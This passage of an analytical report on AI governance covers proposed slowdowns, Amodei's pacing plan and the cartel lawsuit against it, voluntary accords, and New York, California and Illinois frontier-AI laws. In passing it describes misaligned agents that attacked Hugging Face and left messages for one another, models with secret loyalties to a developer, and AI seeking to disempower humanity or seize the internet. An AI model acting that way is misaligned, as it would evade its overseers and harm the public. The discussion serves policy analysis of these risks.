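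**A verified slowdown.** If inspectors could confirm that every leading developer had slowed down, safety researchers would have more time and no developer would fall behind by waiting. The game-theoretic models described earlier suggest when states or companies would keep to an agreement to slow down. However, slowing down does not make existing systems safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already too advanced for safety research to handle stays dangerous during a pause until the research catches up.

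A slowdown gives parliaments time to limit who may command powerful AI. It could also preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began. Enforcing it requires inspectors with the authority to stop other people's work. Barnett and Scher rate a global halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in a bad regime.

Delegation would slow down because new abilities would arrive less often. Companies could still go on handing decisions to the models they already had.

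### Amodei's plan and the cartel charge

Dario Amodei's call to slow down, which other leading executives soon supported, came with a plan. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group might do with greater abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The plan has three steps:

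1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

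Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. He thought that spending one or two more years on alignment before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

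The second step led four consumers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September under the Sherman Act, the main American law against restricting competition. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

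In effect, they accuse the companies of forming a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell or how they price it. The charge has some merit even if every executive is sincere, because an agreement to improve products more slowly can still hurt customers. But the consumers don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, and a limit set by law would not need a private agreement between competitors. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had already asked for something closer to this. They wanted the US government to have the tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

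Competition authorities could also make some kinds of cooperation less legally risky for companies. An article in Lawfare proposes guidance under which officials would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating cooperation as automatically illegal. That would help companies share test results, but agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI is a much bigger step. A later Lawfare article says that the legal problem is most serious for a coordinated pause.

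Other critics think the plan would protect the companies that are already ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Axios' July column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains why safety rules in general raise this worry. The largest companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, but start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

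Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn will eventually apply to join them, and paying evaluators as much as engineers would probably mean depending on the company's own funders.

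Amodei wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, so the point about legal force applies mainly to the voluntary version. The problem with pay would remain unless the money came from another source, such as an industry-wide levy.

Amodei's plan mainly addresses misalignment and racing between companies. It does less to reduce rivalry between states, because he wants to keep the American lead and continue to restrict chip exports to China. The Chinese government could reasonably see that as an offer under which China would slow down and stay behind.

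The three steps are also not designed to stop a developer from seizing power, although Amodei has acknowledged the danger. In January he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", according to an earlier Axios column. Evaluators who can examine a company's training would have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty in a model than auditors who can only question the finished model. But evaluators could do little about a government that misused AI, and the plan would give governments a larger role in controlling AI.

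### What governments and companies have agreed

At the end of September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

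These controls could reduce misalignment, but companies that keep developing AI are still racing each other. Board oversight might restrain a chief executive who wanted to keep the best AI for himself, if the directors were independent of him and knew what he was doing.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

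Testing and alerts are useful against both misaligned systems and misuse by outsiders. An alert about agents leaving messages for one another might have helped other companies before the attack on Hugging Face. But the Call does little about racing, because it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI and the two leading countries did not join. Incident alerts are also a poor defence against a seizure of power, because the people seizing power would have to send them.

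Three American states have gone further by making some duties compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main ones. From 1 January 2027, New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers.

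Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

In June Amodei described the three laws as transparency legislation and said it was time for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Transparency is most useful against accidents and careless releases. It can also ease a race a little if it lets companies see that their rivals are taking precautions.

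California's whistleblower protections come closest to covering a seizure of power by a developer. An engineer who discovered that a chief executive was training a secretly loyal model would have some legal protection for reporting it. This protection will be less useful if AI takes over the company's research, because fewer engineers will be there to notice. The Illinois audits could partly make up for their absence if auditors look for hidden loyalties and have enough access to find them.

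All three laws impose duties on developers, so a government planning to use AI against its own citizens would not have to publish a framework or report an incident under any of them.

### Resilience without choosing a danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, support reforms that don't depend on deciding which danger is greater. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

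They urge governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. If the ministry in the power grid example kept its engineers in practice, they could take over when the AI system became misaligned or was hacked. They could also refuse the president's order, and their skills would let the ministry take back a decision it had delegated. The training would be worth its cost whichever of these failures the minister feared most. If some companies skip such training, their rivals might need a regulator to require it of every company.

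Resilience is probably least useful against the danger that worries Carlsmith and Hubinger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that once someone releases a system that wants to disempower humanity and is powerful enough to do it, social arrangements will have little influence on the outcome. They think society has much more influence over misuse and over gradual losses of control. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's approach doesn't require ranking the dangers, but it depends partly on a forecast. Institutions will have time to adapt if AI's effects arrive as slowly as they expect, but engineers who can run a grid by hand may not be enough if AI improves itself to superintelligence within months.
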